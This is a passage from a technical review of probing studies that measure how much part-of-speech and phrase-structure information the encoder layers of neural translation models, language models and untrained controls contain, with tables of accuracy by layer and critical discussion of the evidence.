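Character-based input helps in every row, but the treebank rows are the most informative. When the test moves from automatic tags on the translation data to treebank tags on other text, the word-based versions lose more than nine points in Arabic and almost six in German. The character-based versions lose less than two points in Arabic and a tenth of a point in German. The word-based versions lose much more because they lack vectors for unfamiliar words, whereas harder treebank tags should have hurt both versions.

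Belinkov and colleagues checked this with an Arabic-Hebrew translator. Character input raised POS accuracy by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words that had not occurred in training. The advantage shrank as words became more frequent in training. Character input helps because the encoder can detect Arabic affixes in a new word, such as the definite article "Al-" and the regular plural ending "-At". Probes on the word-based states often mistook nouns with the article for nouns without it.

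In the study's updated version, POS accuracy from the encoder states fell from 89.6% to 74.1% when the researchers removed attention from the word-based Arabic-English translator. This result is relevant to the experiments of Shi and colleagues, which did not use attention. Without attention, the decoder receives only a summary of the sentence, so training does less to keep each word's state informative. Translation quality also fell, from 24.7 to 11.9 BLEU, so part of the drop in POS accuracy may come from the translator being worse overall.

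### Which layer is best?

For German, French and Czech, the morphology study gives POS accuracies at every layer, using automatic tags and English as the target language.

| Source language | Input | Layer 0 (%) | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | words | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| German | characters | 92.0 | 95.2 | 94.6 |
| French | words | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| French | characters | 92.9 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
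| Czech | words | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |
| Czech | characters | 78.3 | 79.1 | 80.6 |

Belinkov and colleagues state that layer 1 always does best, but the last row is an exception. The last two figures in that row may be swapped by mistake, because the paper's main results for word and character input match layer 2 in every other row but give 79.1% for Czech characters.

They suggest that lower layers focus on word structure and higher layers on meaning. In support, they note that adding a second layer improves the translations, by 1.1 BLEU points for the word-based Arabic-Hebrew system, even though the second layer's states predict POS less accurately than the first's. But the drop in POS accuracy from layer 1 to layer 2 is mostly half a point or less, while the rise from layer 0 to layer 1 is between 2.5 and just over 3 points for German and French.

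The four-layer English translators showed the same large rise, but the best layer varied with the target language. Layer 1 was best for three target languages, while layer 4 was best for Spanish and French, by about half a point. Belinkov and colleagues thought this might be because Spanish and French are similar to English. In two-layer translators, both layers reached 92.7%. Blevins and colleagues found 86.2% at layer 0 of their translation encoder, 92.7% at layer 1 and about 92% at each of the three layers above.

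Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) provided an independent check in *DeepBase*, which presents a general tool for inspecting neural networks. They applied the tool to a public English-German translator with two LSTM layers, and ran the scripts of Belinkov and colleagues on a similar translator that they trained themselves. For each of the more common tags, they measured how often a prediction of that tag was correct. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, although the translators and software differed. The lower layer was again slightly better for most labels.

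They also trained a probe with a penalty for using many units, then counted how many of a layer's 500 units it used. In the upper layer, the probe used 372 units to recognise verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", and nine for punctuation such as the full stop. At least for large and varied classes, this fits Shi and colleagues' conclusion that translation models spread part-of-speech information over many units.

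One layer of context gives nearly all the POS accuracy that any single layer of these encoders can provide. This makes sense because a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself and its near neighbours. The higher layers keep most of the POS information but don't add to it.

### The highest accuracy

In their 2019 article, Belinkov and colleagues reported 95.8% accuracy for English, 5.7 points above the most-frequent-tag baseline of 90.1%, whereas the layer study had found no lead. The probe also beat the baseline for German (94.0% against 88.4%) and French (96.3% against 92.6%).

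The translation models had bidirectional encoders and read their input as single characters. The probe was only linear, but the researchers gave it much more input by joining the states of all four layers and both directions. In the article's experiments with full morphological tags, which add features such as case and gender to the part of speech, the joined layers did better than any layer alone. Layer 1 was the best single layer, so the higher layers must contain information that layer 1 lacks or that is harder to extract from it.

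The article also compares the two ways of getting one vector for a word split into pieces or characters, which are averaging their states and using only the last one. On full morphological tags in German, Czech and Russian, the last state was better than the average by 1.7 to 2.2 points for byte pair pieces and by 1.3 to 4.4 points for characters. An average includes states from before the encoder has read the whole word. In "shooting", for example, the forward network's state after "sho" does not yet reflect the "-ing" that helps to identify the word's form. Averages over characters include more of these incomplete states, which may be why they fall furthest behind in Czech and Russian, where endings carry a lot of grammatical information.

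The researchers also compared the translator with a stricter reference point than the baseline. They trained a network of the same type to output POS tags instead of a translation, froze it, and trained a linear probe on its encoder states. This probe reached 96.0% for English, only 0.2 points more than the probe on the translator's states, so English POS tags were almost as easy to read from the translator's states as from the tagger's. The complete tagging network reached 97.7%. The gap between the two probes was 1.4 points for German and 2.2 for French.

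### Why the studies disagree

| | Layer study | Morphology study | 2019 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source languages | English | Arabic, German, French, Czech | English, German, French |
| Encoder direction | left to right, with a bidirectional variant | not stated | bidirectional |
| Input unit | words | words or characters | characters |
| States given to the probe | one layer | one layer | all four layers joined |
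| Probe | one hidden layer | one hidden layer | linear |
| Source of tags | treebank | treebank and automatic | automatic |
| Baseline | most frequent tag of each word | global majority | most frequent tag of each word |
| Lead over baseline in English | 0 points, or 1.35 bidirectional | no English encoder results | 5.7 points |

The encoder states' lead over the baseline differs by 5.7 points between the two English results. Two thirds of that difference comes from the states' accuracy, which rises 3.8 points, from 92.0% to 95.8%. The rest comes from the baseline, which falls almost 1.9 points, from 91.95% to 90.1%.

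Several changes probably contributed to the higher accuracy. In the layer study, the second direction added 1.3 points. In the 2019 article, character input scored 1.2 points higher than word input for English, though on morphological tags. The rest may come from joining the layers and from the automatic tags, which let the researchers use text similar to the translation data. Only 2.1% of the words in the English test text were out of vocabulary. Automatic tags may also be more regular than human ones, and so easier to predict. Because these changes were made together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

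The baseline probably fell because it had only about 14,500 labelled sentences to learn from instead of 38,000, and a lookup table built from less text has to guess more often. The results of Blevins and colleagues show how much this can affect the comparison. Their labelled text had about 160,000 words, according to Chang and Rafferty, compared with 908,000 in the layer study. Their best translation states were right for 92.7% of the words, hardly more than in the layer study, but led the baseline by almost five points because it scored only 88.0%. However, when Chang and Rafferty used the same text, their own translation states scored slightly below the baseline.

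A weak lookup table also favours character-based encoders for a reason unrelated to the sentence. If the test text contains a new word ending in "-ness", the table defaults to the most common tag, while the encoder can use the ending. The lead of 5.7 points therefore reflects the use of both context and spelling. Words that have more than one tag and are common enough to be in the table, such as "walk", would give a cleaner test, because a predictor that ignores the sentence will mistag some of their occurrences however much labelled text it is trained on.

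## How well do encoder states predict the phrases above a word?

A lookup table that ignores the sentence gets about nine in ten POS tags right, so an encoder can gain only a few points from context. It can gain more on phrase labels, which are harder to predict from the word alone. Blevins and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict a word's parent, grandparent and great-grandparent labels as well as its POS tag, while Shi and colleagues had gone no higher than the smallest phrase. For the grandparent and great-grandparent labels, probes on the best layer of a translation encoder were about 24 percentage points more accurate than probes on its input embeddings.

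### Four networks and four labels

Blevins and colleagues compared four networks trained on different tasks. The first translates English into German, using attention and a four-layer bidirectional LSTM encoder, and has a BLEU score of 21.4. The second is a language model, which predicts the next word. A matching model predicts the previous word, and the probe receives the states of both. The third does semantic role labelling, marking who did what to whom. The fourth is a dependency parser, which is trained on parse trees and also receives the correct POS tags as input.

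The researchers trained a new 300-unit probe for every layer and every label. The labels come from CoNLL-2012, a collection of parsed English news, web text and transcribed speech. The probes trained on its development set, because two of the networks had already used the training set, and the accuracies are for its test set. These are the results for the translation encoder:

| Label | Most-frequent-label baseline (%) | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Best layer minus layer 0 |
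|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS tag | 88.0 | 86.2 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 6.6 |
| Parent | 81.9 | 80.2 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 10.7 |
| Grandparent | 54.2 | 53.7 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 77.8 | 24.1 |
| Great-grandparent | 45.1 | 43.6 | 56.3 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 23.9 |

Layer 0 scores slightly below the baseline on every label, and all higher layers score above it. GloVe embeddings also score below the baseline on every label, as does a stronger version that joins each word's GloVe vector to the average of the vectors around it. Blevins and colleagues give no figures for either GloVe result.

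In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) report GloVe scores for a similar test. They probed CoVe, which joins a word's GloVe vector to its top-layer state in a two-layer English-German translation encoder. Their probe receives the vectors of all the words in a phrase and predicts the phrase's type. Its F1 score was 56.1 with GloVe alone and 81.6 with CoVe. On POS tags, the scores were 85.7 and 94.0. These gains of about 25 and 8 points are close to the 24 and 7 in the table, although naming a given phrase is a different task from naming the second or third phrase above a word.

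### Why context helps more higher in the tree

"The walk through the woods tired us" contains "the" twice. Both are determiners with the parent label NP, so a table with one answer per word can get the part of speech and the parent label right both times. But the grandparent label is NP for the first "the" and PP for the second, so the table will get at least one of them wrong.

This happens very often with higher phrases, so the surrounding words can help an encoder much more there. Their order also matters, and averaging discards it, which may be why averaged context vectors did not help.

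The best layer removes roughly half of layer 0's errors at every height: 47% for POS tags, 54% for parent labels, 52% for grandparent labels and 42% for great-grandparent labels. The gain in points is bigger for the higher labels mainly because layer 0 gets so many of them wrong, so it doesn't mean that the encoder is better at high phrases than at parts of speech. Even at layer 4, the probe mislabels almost a third of the great-grandparents.

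### Which words belong together?

A phrase label identifies the kind of phrase a word is in, but not the other words in that phrase. Blevins and colleagues therefore added a test on pairs of words. The probe receives the states of two words, along with their element-by-element product, and predicts whether one depends directly on the other in a dependency tree. Half the pairs contain a word and its true parent. In the other half, a random word from the same sentence replaces the parent, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

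GloVe scored exactly 50%, which is suspiciously low because the words alone provide some information about the answer. For instance, "the" is rarely the parent of anything. Layer 0 of the translation encoder, which has no more access to context than GloVe, reached 61%. The probe most likely failed to learn the task from GloVe vectors, so the result is poor evidence that the vectors contain nothing useful.

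The translation encoder peaked at 73% in layer 1 and then dropped to 63% in layers 2, 3 and 4. The language model and the role labeller both peaked in layer 3, at 80% and 79%, and the parser reached 95% in layer 4. The translator is therefore an exception to Blevins and colleagues' claim that deeper layers do best here too. The layer with the best grandparent labels is hardly better than the input embeddings for identifying which words belong together. Perhaps the upper layers keep the type of phrase a word is in but lose the particular words it goes with. The experiment can't confirm that, but it suggests that good phrase labels don't imply a stored parse tree.

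### Does the target language matter?

Chang and Rafferty used the same four labels and the same labelled text to compare target languages. They trained translators from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, plus an English autoencoder, on the same 11 million sentences from UN documents. The encoders were four-layer LSTMs that read only from left to right. They trained 20 probes on the top layer for each combination of target language and label, each probe from a different random start.

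All five translators beat the most-frequent-label baseline on the three phrase labels, by a small margin for parent labels and a large one for the two higher labels. The autoencoder did not consistently beat the baseline. *Emergence of Hierarchical Syntax in Neural Machine Translation*, Chang's longer account of the same experiments, reports that the autoencoder's accuracies were 15 to 30 points below the translators'.

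The translators scored slightly below the baseline on POS tags, although the English-German encoder of Blevins and colleagues had beaten it on the same text. Chang and Rafferty suggest that POS may be less useful for translation than other features, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since English parts of speech should not be much more useful for translating into German than into French. A more likely cause is that Chang and Rafferty's encoders had no access to later words and had trained only on UN documents, which are very unlike web text or telephone conversations. Chang's other explanation, that the top layer's state may no longer identify the word precisely, also seems plausible. The lookup table always receives the exact word, out of some 14,000 types.

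The five translation models' scores were within two points of each other on each of the phrase labels, and the same labels tended to be easy or hard to predict across models. Chang and Rafferty computed an F1 score for each individual label, such as "grandparent is a noun phrase", and correlated these scores between target languages. The correlations were above 0.93 for POS tags, 0.98 for parent labels and 0.99 for the two higher labels. Frequency alone doesn't explain why some labels were harder than others. Noun phrases make up 25% of grandparent labels and question clauses only 0.6%, but both had F1 scores of about 0.6.

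Chang and Rafferty conclude that the encoders learn similar English syntax whatever the target language. The small differences in accuracy support this, but I would put less weight on the correlations.

Some labels are harder than others, and any encoder of this design may struggle with the same ones. The researchers also trained LSTMs of the same architecture directly on the phrase labels, without translation, and compared great-grandparent accuracy sentence by sentence. Accuracies for any two target languages correlated above 0.85, and the translation encoders' average correlated at 0.84 with the accuracy of the directly trained networks. So two networks hardly need a shared target task to succeed and fail on the same sentences.

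Chang could train only one translator per language, so a small difference between two languages may just reflect variation between training runs. The five languages also have similar word order. Four usually put the subject before the verb and the object after it, and Arabic often does too. Japanese or Korean, where the verb comes last, would be a harder test.

Translation quality seemed to vary much more than syntax did, with BLEU scores from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. Chang and Rafferty infer that translation depends heavily on things other than syntax, such as word forms. That is probably true, but BLEU scores are not directly comparable across languages. A translator has more ways to miss the reference word in a language with many word forms. Chang also notes that the decoder could account for some of the variation, since the probes examine only the encoder.

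### Which sentences go wrong?

To find out what the encoders rely on, Chang and Rafferty averaged the five translators' great-grandparent accuracies for each sentence. Among complete sentences from written sources, they then read the 50 with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest.

| | 50 best sentences | 50 worst sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.9% | 31.0% |
| Average length | 9.3 words | 21.7 words |
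| Infinitive phrases | 26 | 5 |
| Sentences with negation | 13 | 4 |
| Questions | 2 | 10 |
| Sentences with an omitted "to be" or an appositive | 0 | 16 |
| Embedded sentences introduced by an earlier word | 9 | 5 |
| Embedded sentences introduced by a later word | 0 | 10 |

They conclude that the encoders depend on explicit cues, such as "to" before an infinitive or "not" in a negated clause. The worst sentences more often lack such a word. For example, "He pronounced the homework finished" omits "was", and the appositive in "Grant, the star baker" omits "who is". Six of the nine embedded sentences in the best group lacked "that", but five of those six followed a verb that usually introduces a clause, so the verb itself could serve as the cue.

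The worst sentences are more than twice as long as the best, but this explains only part of the difference in omitted words. If the best group had as many sentences with omissions per word as the worst, it would have about seven instead of none. Length also can't explain the differences in infinitives and negations, which are more common in the shorter sentences.

The result for infinitives has another possible explanation. In treebank trees, "want to eat" stacks verb phrases and clauses on top of each other, so the label three levels up is very often VP or S. A probe could learn this from the words "to" and "eat" with little help from the encoder. The translators' accuracy per sentence correlates at 0.60 with that of the lookup table, so a sentence's words partly determine how easy it is. Questions may be hard because UN documents contain few of them.

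The last row of the table reflects a left-to-right encoder's inability to revise the states of an embedded sentence after reading "said Alex". Chang and Rafferty compare this with human readers, who also stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell" but can then reread it. Adding layers doesn't remove the limit. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) reports it in a much deeper network, tested on Greek relative clauses. A probe for sentence type was at chance in every layer until the words that define the clause appeared, after which it was above chance from the early layers on.

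### Is the limit in the encoder or in the task?

Predicting a label from only the words so far is sometimes impossible, so low accuracy does not necessarily indicate a weakness in the encoder. Comparing the encoder with Chang and Rafferty's other two models helps to separate these causes, because those models also received only the sentence up to the current word.

LSTMs trained directly on the labels did worse than probes on the translation encoders' states for all three phrase labels, and the gap grew for phrases higher in the parse tree. The LSTMs had to learn both English and the task from only about 160,000 labelled words. The translation encoders had already processed 11 million sentences, so the probes needed the labelled words only to learn to predict labels from the encoders' states.

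The other was a parser based on a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), which is a list of rules, such as "a clause consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. The parser looks for the most probable tree. It was 7 to 9 points less accurate overall than the neural models. However, on the 50 sentences where the translators did worst, it was 9 points more accurate than the translators and 6 points more accurate than the directly trained LSTMs. It also parsed some sentences perfectly that the translators did badly on.

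Chang and Rafferty take this as a sign that recurrent networks can learn only certain kinds of syntax. The comparison on the 50 worst sentences is weak evidence for that, because they chose sentences on which the translators failed. Almost any model that makes different mistakes would look good on them. The correlations over all sentences are more useful. The parser's accuracy correlates at only 0.61 with the translators' and 0.59 with the directly trained LSTMs', compared with 0.84 between the two neural models. So the parser fails on different sentences, and some of the labels that the translators miss are predictable from the words read so far. The cause could be the recurrent architecture or the small amount of labelled text, which a model with built-in grammar rules may use more efficiently.

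### Do deeper layers hold higher phrases?

Blevins and colleagues' best-known claim is that deeper layers of the network correspond to higher levels of the syntax tree. They suggest that each layer may build something more abstract from the simpler syntax captured by the layer below. They state in their abstract that this correspondence appears in every case.

The usual evidence is the layer at which accuracy peaks for each label. The table below also shows how much of the total gain over layer 0 is already present at layer 1, calculated from the labels' accuracies.

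| Network | POS tag | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | layer 1 (100%) | layer 3 (89%) | layer 4 (71%) | layer 4 (53%) |
| Role labeller | layer 1 (100%) | layer 2 (82%) | layer 3 (71%) | layer 3 (49%) |
| Dependency parser | layer 0 (no gain) | layer 3 (71%) | layer 4 (72%) | layer 4 (50%) |
| Language model | layer 2 (65%) | layer 2 (54%) | layer 2 (39%) | layer 2 (21%) |

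The peaks support the claim for three networks and contradict it for the language model, where all four labels peak at layer 2. Some peaks are also weak evidence. For the translator, accuracy on parent labels is highest at layer 3 by only 0.05 points, or about 80 words in a test set of roughly 160,000. Blevins and colleagues report a single accuracy for each layer, so their results don't show whether a retrained network would peak at the same layer. The parser's POS accuracy peaks at layer 0 because its input includes the correct tags.

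The percentages are more consistent. In every network, including the language model, great-grandparent labels depend most on the layers above the first. In the translator, accuracy from layer 1 to layer 4 rises by 11.2 points for great-grandparent labels, 7.0 for grandparent labels and 1.1 for parent labels, while POS accuracy falls slightly. Differences of 7 and 11 points are far too large to result from chance in sampling the test words. Higher labels therefore benefit more from extra layers, but there is little evidence that each height corresponds to a separate layer.

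A similar debate followed for BERT, a Transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that simpler linguistic tasks generally resolve in lower layers, although the order can differ in single sentences. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reanalysed this study and a related one and called the evidence inconclusive. In one task, a middle layer and a top layer differed by only 0.3 points, and in their own experiments the preferred layers changed with the random seed. They also objected to averaging layer numbers, since the step from layer 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 11 to 12.

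*Derivational Probing* (2025) still uses such an average but applies it to parts of a single dependency tree. In BERT, links inside short phrases emerged in lower layers than links between the main verb and its dependents. In GPT-2, a left-to-right language model, both emerged at about the same depth. If this difference holds up, the order depends on the kind of network, which would fit the language model's odd row above.

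### Height or just more context?

A higher phrase usually covers more words, so a layer could improve the prediction of great-grandparent labels just by storing more of the surrounding words, without representing any phrases. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, call this the context-only hypothesis, under which the probe works out the label from the identities of neighbouring words contained in the state.

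Probes trained to name the neighbouring words measured how much of this information is available in BERT and in ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers.

| Word to identify | BERT, best layer | Accuracy (%) | ELMo, best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 2 | 51.2 | 1 | 43.9 |
| Next word | 3 | 62.3 | 1 | 43.7 |
| Two words away | 6 | 24.2 | 1 | 21.5 |
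| Three words away | 5 | 14.7 | 1 | 12.8 |

In BERT, more distant words are easiest to recover from deeper layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that this could explain why labels that need wider context peak later, and they include the translation studies among the results it might explain. But ELMo is much closer in design to the translation encoder of Blevins and colleagues, and its best layer is the same at every distance. Accuracy falls by about a quarter from layer 1 to layer 2 for near and distant words alike. The explanation therefore has support in BERT but not in ELMo, though it could still be right for translation encoders if their upper layers store the categories of distant words instead of the exact words, which this test would largely miss.

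Other results show that a few neighbouring words can help a lot. Tenney and colleagues gave a probe ELMo's context-free word vectors plus a window of two words on either side, and it matched the full ELMo model at labelling phrases. However, the probe was given the start and end of each phrase, which makes the task much more local than predicting a great-grandparent label.

English phrase structure is also fairly easy to guess locally. As Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) note in *Physics of Language Models*, the phrase above an adverb followed by an adjective is almost certainly an adjective phrase. They found that GPT-2 models with only about 100,000 weights could learn a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, so they designed harder grammars that produce locally ambiguous strings hundreds of symbols long. Linear probes on GPT models trained on these strings still recovered the labels above each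 symbol almost perfectly. A network can thus learn to represent tree structure that is hard to guess from neighbouring symbols, though this doesn't establish that LSTM translators do so for English.

Artificial trees can also make it harder to tell a phrase's height from its width. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences from trees in which every node has exactly two children, and trained Transformers with as many layers as the trees had levels. Successive layers reconstructed successive levels of the tree. But each step up the tree doubles the number of symbols covered, from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, so the result equally shows successive layers combining information over longer distances.

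English trees are less regular, which allows a better test: comparing long and short phrases at the same height. In "The walk through the woods tired us", the grandparent of "us" is the two-word verb phrase "tired us", while the grandparent of the first "the" is a five-word noun phrase. If the translator's fourth layer improved predictions of grandparent labels only for long phrases, wider context would be the likely cause. If it improved them just as much for short phrases, height itself would matter. Blevins and colleagues did not split their accuracies by phrase length, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

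## How much of the accuracy comes from learning to translate?

Even an untrained encoder, with random weights, produces states that depend on context. Its vector for "walk" after "the" differs from its vector for "walk" after "they", and a probe can use the difference. A probe that beats the most-frequent-tag baseline therefore doesn't prove that the encoder learned any grammar from translating. Measuring what training adds requires running the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder and on copies trained for other tasks, and Zhang and Bowman did both. When their probes had plenty of labelled text, the untrained encoder's lead over the baseline in POS accuracy was about 60% of the translation encoder's lead. When labelled text was scarce, the untrained encoder fell below the baseline.

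### Four training tasks on the same sentences

Blevins and colleagues had compared encoders trained on several tasks, but each task had its own training data. Zhang and Bowman used the same 5 million English sentences, mostly news, and LSTM encoders of the same size for every task. One network translated the sentences into German, an autoencoder copied them, and a skip-thought network generated a neighbouring sentence. A bidirectional language model joined the states of a forward and a backward network, as in the study by Blevins and colleagues. An untrained encoder kept its initial random weights.

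Besides the 45 POS tags of the Penn Treebank, the probes predicted 1,327 supertags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). A supertag encodes how a word combines with its neighbours. The verbs in "The walk tired us" and "The walk ended" both have the POS tag VBD, but their supertags differ. "Tired" has the supertag `(S\NP)/NP` because it takes a noun phrase on its right ("us") and then one on its left ("The walk") to form a clause. "Ended" takes only the noun phrase on its left, so its supertag is `S\NP`.

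The table gives accuracies for the better of each network's two layers. The autoencoder and skip-thought figures are for the versions without attention, which did better than those with it.

| What predicts the tag | POS, all probe data (%) | POS, 1% of it (%) | Supertags, all probe data (%) | Supertags, 1% of it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-frequent-tag baseline | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
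| Untrained encoder | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Autoencoder | 92.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 68.7 |
| Skip-thought | 94.3 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 81.2 |
| Bidirectional language model | 96.6 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.0 |

With all the probe data, the translation encoder beats the baseline by 6.1 points on POS tags and 20.6 points on supertags. The untrained encoder beats it by 3.8 and 13.8 points, so learning to translate accounts for the remaining 2.3 and 6.8 points. These gains are the smaller share of each lead, but they remove more than a third of the untrained encoder's POS errors and almost half of its supertag errors.

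In the layer study, POS accuracy rose by 4.1 points from layer 0 to layer 1, but a good part of that gain may have nothing to do with translation. The same step adds 3.5 points in Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder, compared with 5.7 in their translation encoder. The layer study reports no POS results for an untrained encoder to compare against.

### What a probe can read from random weights

Cutting the probe's training data to 1% of the labelled sentences widens the gap between the translation encoder and the untrained one from 2.3 to 18.4 points on POS tags. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that, given enough examples, a probe on random states can memorise which tag goes with which combination of words. It can do so because an untrained encoder gives every word a random vector and mixes the vectors of neighbouring words in a fixed way, so the same few words always produce much the same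 state. The field of reservoir computing uses the same setup, training only the classifier that reads the states of a random recurrent network.

Memorising needs a lot of labelled text, because random vectors don't reflect any similarity between words. A probe that has learned that "walk" is a noun after "the" has learned little about "walk" after "a", because the vectors for "the" and "a" are unrelated. A trained encoder can give them similar vectors, so the probe learns about both from one example. The full labelled text has roughly 900,000 words, enough to cover most common word combinations. One percent of it covers very few, so the context is mostly noise to the probe, and the untrained encoder's first layer does worse than its own random embeddings (74.5% against 79.1%).

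When labels are scarce, much of the advantage of training on translation is already present in the embeddings. At layer 0, the translation model scores 88.2% with 1% of the probe data, 9.1 points more than the untrained model. With all the data, both score 90.2%, because the probe has seen nearly every word often enough to memorise its vector, even if that vector is random.

To test this explanation directly, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to predict the word a fixed number of positions away from a given state, choosing from about 1,000 moderately frequent words. The probes did better on the untrained encoders than on any trained one, so the trained encoders' higher tagging accuracy can't be due to a more complete record of the neighbouring words. The trained encoders might still store coarser information about the neighbours, such as "the previous word is a determiner", which would help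 a probe predict the tag but not the neighbouring word.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, offer a reason why the untrained encoders retain so much information about their input. Training teaches a network to discard input details that don't help with its task, which an untrained network has not learned to do.

Researchers still use a refined form of this control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomised versions of it. These versions keep BERT's trained embeddings and randomise only the weights of the layers above, so the difference in scores reflects only what those layers learned. Zhang and Bowman randomised the embeddings as well, so their gap includes the 9.1 points at layer 0. Using 100 versions also shows how much the random scores vary, which makes it possible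 to test whether the trained model's lead could be due to chance. Zhang and Bowman had two untrained encoders, whose best scores differed by 0.1 points with all the probe data, but by 1.1 points on supertags with 1% of it.

### Which layer effects need training?

Several studies found that POS accuracy peaks at layer 1, and the untrained encoder shows the same peak, with 93.7% at layer 1 and 90.5% at layer 2. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the peak may be a property of stacked LSTMs that has little to do with the training task, whereas Belinkov and colleagues took it as a sign that lower layers specialise in word structure. Training on translation reduces the difference between the layers. Zhang and Bowman's translation encoder with attention scores 95.9% at layer 1 and 96.0% at layer 2.

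Without attention, the translation encoder still reaches 95.8% accuracy at layer 1 but drops to 92.9% at layer 2, below the untrained encoder's first layer. The large loss that Belinkov and colleagues saw when they removed attention may therefore be worst in the upper layer.

The results differ for labels that describe relations between words. Belinkov and colleagues (2019) used a linear probe to predict the type of link between two words in a dependency tree, such as subject or object, from the states of both words. They ran the probe on four-layer models that translate from English, an English autoencoder, and translation models with random weights.

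The random network improved from layer 0 to layer 1, since even random mixing brings in some context, and then got much worse with every further layer. The translation models improved at every layer, and their lead over the autoencoder grew at higher layers. At layer 4 they reached 88% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the autoencoder. Stacking layers is therefore not enough to make higher layers better at syntax.

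The article also shows that the trained upper layers help when the two words are far apart. Accuracy on distant words falls by as much as 25% in the lower layers, but by under 5% in the higher layers. If phrase labels work the same way, training also caused the rise in accuracy from layer 1 to layer 4 that Blevins and colleagues found for grandparent and great-grandparent labels.

### Copying instead of translating

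Comparing a translation model with an autoencoder isolates the effect of the task, since both have the same architecture and source sentences. In Belinkov and colleagues' layer study, the English autoencoder reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6. Its POS accuracy was 87.4% at layer 0 (the embeddings), rose to 89.4% at layer 1 and fell to 86.9% at layer 4. The translation models stayed near 92% from layer 1 upwards.

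The morphology study found the same in other languages. For German, probes reached 93.5% accuracy on the translator into English and 89.3% on the autoencoder. For Czech, the figures were 75.7% and 71.8%. Belinkov and colleagues concluded that better translators have more informative states, but that a high BLEU score is little evidence of informative states when the network only has to reproduce its input.

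Comparing a translation encoder with an autoencoder can exaggerate what translation teaches. Shi and colleagues treated the autoencoder as a floor in 2016, since copying requires only that the states keep words apart. But in the table above, Zhang and Bowman's autoencoder scores 1.6 points below the untrained encoder on POS tags and 1.7 below it on supertags when the probe has all its training data. The autoencoder's second layer reaches only 70.7% on POS tags, almost 20 points below the baseline. Training to copy evidently makes the context harder to read from the states than random weights do. As a result, the translation encoder's lead on POS tags is 3.9 points over the autoencoder but 2.3 over the untrained encoder. With scarce labels the order reverses, and the autoencoder beats the untrained encoder by 6.6 points.

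### Translation or language modelling?

Zhang and Bowman's title states that language modelling teaches more syntax than translation, and their bidirectional language model has the highest score in every column. When trained on only 1 million sentences, a language model scored 96.4% on POS tags and 92.5% on supertags, slightly more than the translator trained on 5 million pairs. Language models don't need translated text, so they can train on far more data. The extra data helped only a little here, as POS accuracy was 97.0% with 15 million sentences and 96.9% with 63 million.

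The margins are small, however. When both are trained on 5 million sentences, the language model leads by 0.6 points on POS tags and 0.4 on supertags, and the comparison uses only one trained network of each kind. Zhang and Bowman suggest one reason for the lead. A language model has to predict a word from every state, much as the probe predicts a tag from every state, while a translation encoder gets only indirect feedback through the decoder.

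Access to context on both sides of a word matters more than the choice between these two tasks. A left-to-right language model trained on 5 million sentences scored 84.0% on supertags, below the untrained bidirectional encoder's 85.4%, because many supertags depend on the words that follow. With only 1% of the probe data, however, the trained left-to-right model was ahead by more than 13 points.

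Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, collected POS results from several studies of recurrent networks. They found that translation models scored well above autoencoders and close to language models. Belinkov and colleagues add that in other experiments they ran, language models matched translation models on POS tags and word structure but did worse on semantic tags.

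The comparison between translation and language modelling can depend on which layer is probed. Voita and colleagues trained Transformers with the same architecture on the same English sentences for both tasks. In the language model, the higher layers lost information about the current word and gained information about the next one, which the top layer has to predict. The translation encoder lost much less, since its top layer doesn't predict words and only has to provide input to the decoder. They relate this to the results of Blevins and colleagues, where probing accuracy for phrase labels fell in the upper layers of the language model but kept rising in those of the translation model.

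This may explain why a later comparison came out so strongly in favour of translation. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, trained five 12-layer Transformers on comparable data in six languages and probed only the final states. These are the English POS accuracies:

| Network | Training task | Probe on frozen states (%) |
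|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | translation | 92.2 |
| Encoder and decoder | restoring damaged text | 78.9 |
| Single stack | predicting the next word | 69.1 |
| Single stack | predicting the next word, in a sentence followed by its translation | 63.0 |
| Single stack | filling in hidden words | 37.9 |

The comparison between the top two rows is the fairest, because both networks have a separate encoder and only the task differs. The single-stack networks were probed right before the step that outputs a word, where Voita and colleagues would expect the current word's properties to have faded. A score of 37.9% is far below what a lookup table usually gets for English. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights on the tags, the same network reached 96.0%, level with the translator. They trained each network only once, call their evidence tentative, and suspect that the best training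 task depends on the architecture.

### Does the target language matter?

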